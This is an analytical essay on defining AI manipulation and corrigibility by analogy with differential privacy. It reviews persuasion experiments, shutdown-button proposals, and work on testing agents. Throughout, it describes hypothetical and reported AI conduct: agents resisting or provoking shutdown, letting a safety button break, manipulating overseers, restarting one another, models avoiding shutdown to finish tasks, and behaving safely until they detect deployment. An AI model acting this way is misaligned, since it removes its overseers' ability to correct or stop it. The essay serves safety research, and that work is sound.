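In differential privacy, the probabilities come from noise that the designer adds, so the designer can calculate them. The probabilities in the condition above also depend on how a person will respond to an argument, and nobody has a reliable formula for that. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a conversation, either.

Randomized experiments can serve as audits instead. If the inequality holds for every individual, it also holds for the average over a large group. A big enough difference between randomly chosen groups therefore refutes the claim that it holds for everyone, though a small difference does not confirm it.

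The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most realistic so far. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued covertly against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The last row of the table concerns a basic income of $1,500 a month:

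| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

If 40% of participants would otherwise have taken the side the chatbot argued for, and δ is negligible, the open conversation shows that ε is at least about 0.35. The covert campaign gives no lower bound above zero on this measure, because its interval includes zero.

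The effects did not accumulate as the worst-case bound allows. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in them over time. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. A more determined company might have a larger effect, since the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. But users rated even this version as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

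Other experiments measure what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots hid their purpose while urging people to sign real petitions, and control groups discussed neutral topics such as recycling.

All these experiments report averages. A rise of one percentage point could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to agree, or that one person in a hundred became certain to. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the privacy-style condition would allow the first but forbid the second. An experiment that measures each participant's final choice once can't distinguish the two.

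## Can corrigibility be defined this way?

Manipulation is especially worrying when its target is the person who decides whether to switch the AI system off. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers and doesn't interfere with them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that systems with almost any goal have a reason to resist, because they will usually achieve less of the goal once they are off. They study the problem through a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and list five desiderata:

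1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It creates subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Desiderata 2 and 3 resemble differential privacy because they concern something the agent's behaviour must not depend on. Desideratum 1 is the opposite, since pressing the button should change the agent's behaviour completely.

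### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work. If shutting down earns it nothing, it has a reason to prevent a press. If shutting down earns 200, it has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting the reward so that the agent never cares which happens. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N measures the ordinary goal and U_S rewards a safe shutdown. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

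f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not anyone presses the button. This value doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so the agent won't give up any utility to change that probability.

This fits the template exactly. Two situations are neighbours if they differ only in how likely the overseers are to press the button. Until they press it, the agent acts the same way in both situations, so ε and δ are zero.

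But such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that halts the machines on shutdown takes a little longer to write, so the agent earns 99 points for it instead of 100. If the machines keep running after a press, U_S is −1,000. The correction cancels that loss and still gives the agent 100 points, so it writes software that leaves the machines running. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however large the damage.

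The agent also has an incentive to influence which events coincide with a press. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points. If the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies heads, and the plan is worth 10. So the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck, which violates desideratum 3.

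*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a later variant, causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both cases with fixed weights, as if its actions could not affect which one occurs. With equal weights, the software that halts the machines scores 99 + 0 and the other scores 100 − 1,000, so the agent includes the halt function. This agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the real probability of a press, so its ε is also zero. The inequality therefore can't distinguish an agent that maintains its button from one that lets it break.

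As with honesty, the definition must limit what behaviour may depend on and also specify what it must respond to. The second condition is easier to check for corrigibility than for honesty, because an inspector can press a button but can't see a belief. It could require the whole system to stop with probability at least 1 − η after the button is pressed. "Stop" would still need a careful definition. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it halted its cranes at once, but dismantling what it had built would require it to keep running for days.

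### Deference from uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the agent a reason to want its off switch. Their robot tries to maximize what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(u) · u] − max{E[u], 0},

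where u is the action's value to the human and π(u) is the probability that the human allows it. If the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative.

Suppose a robot's action is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, and at 40% it is worth 2, no better than acting at once. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider appropriate in some cases. They note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

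Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty protects only against mistakes the designers allowed for. A system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug provides more of it, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Even a robot with the right goals may resist shutdown because it knows something the human doesn't, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a generalization of the off-switch game that *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites.

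The result also requires an agent that is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for any goal and reports that the method meets every desideratum except the one about successors, which requires an extension. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled, so the off-switch result would not apply to them. It also notes Paul Christiano's opposing view, that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, and finds that no existing result settles the question.

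### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a property of behaviour, so an inspector needn't know what motivates the agent. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, let S = 0 mean that the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and let U be the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** Pr[S = 0 | do(H = 0)] = 1.
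- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** the human's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least zero.

The "do" means someone intervenes to send the request, even when the human would not have sent one. Without the condition on caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

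Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never leaves the human worse off, in expectation, than the neutral level of zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would leave the human at or above zero in expectation.

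They also show why it isn't enough for an agent to shut down whenever the human would want it to. Imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she says. It shuts down at the right times, but it will fail her if her values change and she simply wants it to obey. Obedience and vigilance together are exactly what an agent needs to remain at least as good as shutdown under such changes, as long as the changes don't make the human less vigilant.

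The guarantee applies to a pair of one agent and one human, so an agent that is instructable with an alert engineer may not be with a tired one. The definition of vigilance also depends on the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it. Some manipulation also remains possible. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still prefer to let it continue.

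### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if they prefer what they expect without a press, and will try to cause a press if they prefer what they expect with one. More patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. A small bonus is enough to end indifference. For example, a person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a dollar. But someone who can't decide between two careers may still be undecided after one employer adds a dollar to the salary. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

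In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Critics replied that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose strategies that are worse in every respect than some alternative. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to the contrary.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The researchers scored an agent's neutrality as

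−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the game. The score is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. The trained agents came close to this, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

This proposal is the closest to differential privacy, because the agent chooses randomly and the probabilities must not depend on what a longer life offers. An auditor could estimate an ε. If an agent chose the longer game 50% of the time when it offered one extra coin and 60% of the time when it offered a hundred, its chance of choosing the shorter game would fall from 50% to 40%. With a negligible δ, ε would be at least ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22.

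Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. A neutral agent extends it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps contain. This is partly intended, since an agent that would give something up to keep running longer would also give something up to avoid shutdown. But a delivery robot that treated recharging its battery the same way would be of little use, so designers would have to decide which extensions the agent should be neutral about.

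Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to comply. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it is weaker as a basis for a guarantee because it relies on the agent having roughly the right values, and corrigibility is supposed to help when the agent doesn't have them.

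### Five ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. It maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights that prevent the task from outweighing the others. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting alone then gains 68 points, while the agent could gain at most 67 from truthfulness, fewer side effects and the task combined.

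Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The result follows largely from rewarding those things directly. Soares and colleagues had warned against the similar approach of penalizing deception, because an agent that still gains from misleading its overseers will look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Nayebi's agent gains nothing by acting without approval, but its task still gives it a reason to obtain approval, and it might do so with true but misleading statements. Nayebi replies that the fourth goal blocks such statements when they would lead to irreversible outcomes, but this requires a good measure of irreversibility.

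In practice, developers would have to learn these measures from data. Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation in one round by C · ε. Here ε combines the agent's planning error with four times the error in its learned utility, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. The abstract refers to mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories, which tests on sample cases can't establish. Private training can limit the influence of even the most unusual record by clipping its gradient, but nobody has a similar way to cap the error of a learned measure of truthfulness.

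The theorem for T rounds is much weaker. Its bound is

Pr[any violation] ≤ ε_γ · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where ε_γ is again an error term, C_Δ depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values each round relative to the one before. The last factor appears because a violation in a late round costs the agent few discounted points, so a nearly optimal plan may still contain one. The theorem's conditions on the weights can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent hardly plans ahead at all. With γ = 0.05, the last factor is about 170,000 for five rounds and 500 billion for ten, so even a tiny error makes the bound exceed 1.

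Two other parts of the theorem have similar problems. One limits the probability that human control, measured from 0 to 1, erodes past a chosen level, but the limit is above 60% for any level below 1. The other guarantees a net benefit to the human, but only if every round achieves the highest possible task utility and the error is zero. In the 2026 version, Nayebi keeps these formulas but drops the earlier claim that this is the first implementable framework, and says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

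Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing while P runs and misbehaves if P finishes. A program that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This doesn't rule out proofs for particular agents. Differential privacy is also undecidable for arbitrary programs, as the same argument shows with a program that publishes its dataset if P finishes, yet people prove it for the programs they design. The result matters most for an agent that someone has hacked, since its design is then unknown.

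Nayebi states that a fast randomized test can determine whether an agent's chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps is exactly zero. (Differential privacy serves only to protect confidential information during the inspection.) This claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Certifying the agent would mean proving that the puzzle has no solution, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can do that in general.

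### Subagents and surrounding software

The proposals differ in what they prove and in how far the guarantee extends:

| Proposal | What the proof concerns | Subagents and successors |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An ideal maximizer of a given utility function | The agent has no reason to make them obedient |
| Off-switch game | An ideal robot serving a human's unknown utility | Not modelled |
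| Shutdown instructability | One agent's behaviour with one human | Must shut down with the agent |
| Incomplete preferences | The preferences of an agent after training | Outside Thornley's definition of shutdownable |
| Five ranked utilities | An ideal maximizer, with bounds for learned approximations | Inherit the same five goals |

Unlike the proof for private training, none of these proofs is about a training algorithm. Nobody has proved that a training method produces an agent with the preferences in the table, though Cullen and colleagues have experimental evidence that one can in small games.

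Composition would mean that corrigible agents form a corrigible system, but this can fail. Suppose two servers each run an agent that obeys its own shutdown button, and each restarts the other if it goes silent for a minute. An operator who presses the buttons one at a time, more than a minute apart, will never stop the system, although each agent obeys every press. If the requirement covers the whole system, as it does for Carey and Everitt, someone has to analyse all of it. Small failure probabilities, however, add up as δ does. If each of 100 subagents fails to stop with probability at most one in 10,000, the chance that any of them keeps running is at most 1%.

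Successors also include later versions of the same agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) distinguishes passing current tests from remaining teachable after self-modification. An agent could lose the ability to learn from corrections without ever resisting one.

The software around an agent corresponds to post-processing in differential privacy. If the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed, a program that sees only the agent's outputs can't introduce such a dependence. Obedience isn't preserved in the same way, because a wrapper that restarts any agent that stops before finishing its task will undo even a perfectly obedient shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer. The proof covers only "non-hostile universes",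 where nothing is strong enough to break the layer.

### Tests that an agent can recognize

Auditors can easily test whether an agent shuts down when asked. If it obeys all 300 requests in a test, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in similar situations. In published experiments, some capable language models have avoided shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions often reduced or removed the behaviour.

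An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reports that researchers have already observed models behaving safely until they detect real deployment. The differential privacy template suggests requiring an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use to be nearly indistinguishable. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a failure rate of 1% in tests would imply at most about 1.1% in use. But checking this would require data on how the agent responds to real shutdowns, including those it has the most reason to resist, and such data may not exist for a dangerous system.

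### Whether a partial definition helps

Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance with probability one, and argue that anything weaker guarantees nothing. Their proof allows the human to have any utility function, so one lapse can do unlimited harm. But if the harm from disobedience is at most D, an agent that disobeys with probability η does at most ηD of harm in expectation. For a coding agent on a company's server, D might be an hour of lost work, because an engineer can cut the power. A definition stated in terms of η lets the company compare products, set a limit for a whole system and notice when an update raises η.

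The same failure rate could be dangerously reassuring for an agent that can prevent its own shutdown. Such an agent might obey a thousand trivial requests but resist the one that threatens its goal, and if it succeeds, there may be no later chance to correct it. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, whereas a failure rate from tests is an average over the requests that someone thought to test. Even perfect obedience would not prevent harm from the human's own mistakes. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, for instance if its overseer approves a harmful action.

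A graded measure of corrigibility is most useful for systems that people can stop without the agent's cooperation. For an agent that could block its own shutdown, the measure would also need a worst-case proof, and no existing proof applies to a trained language model.
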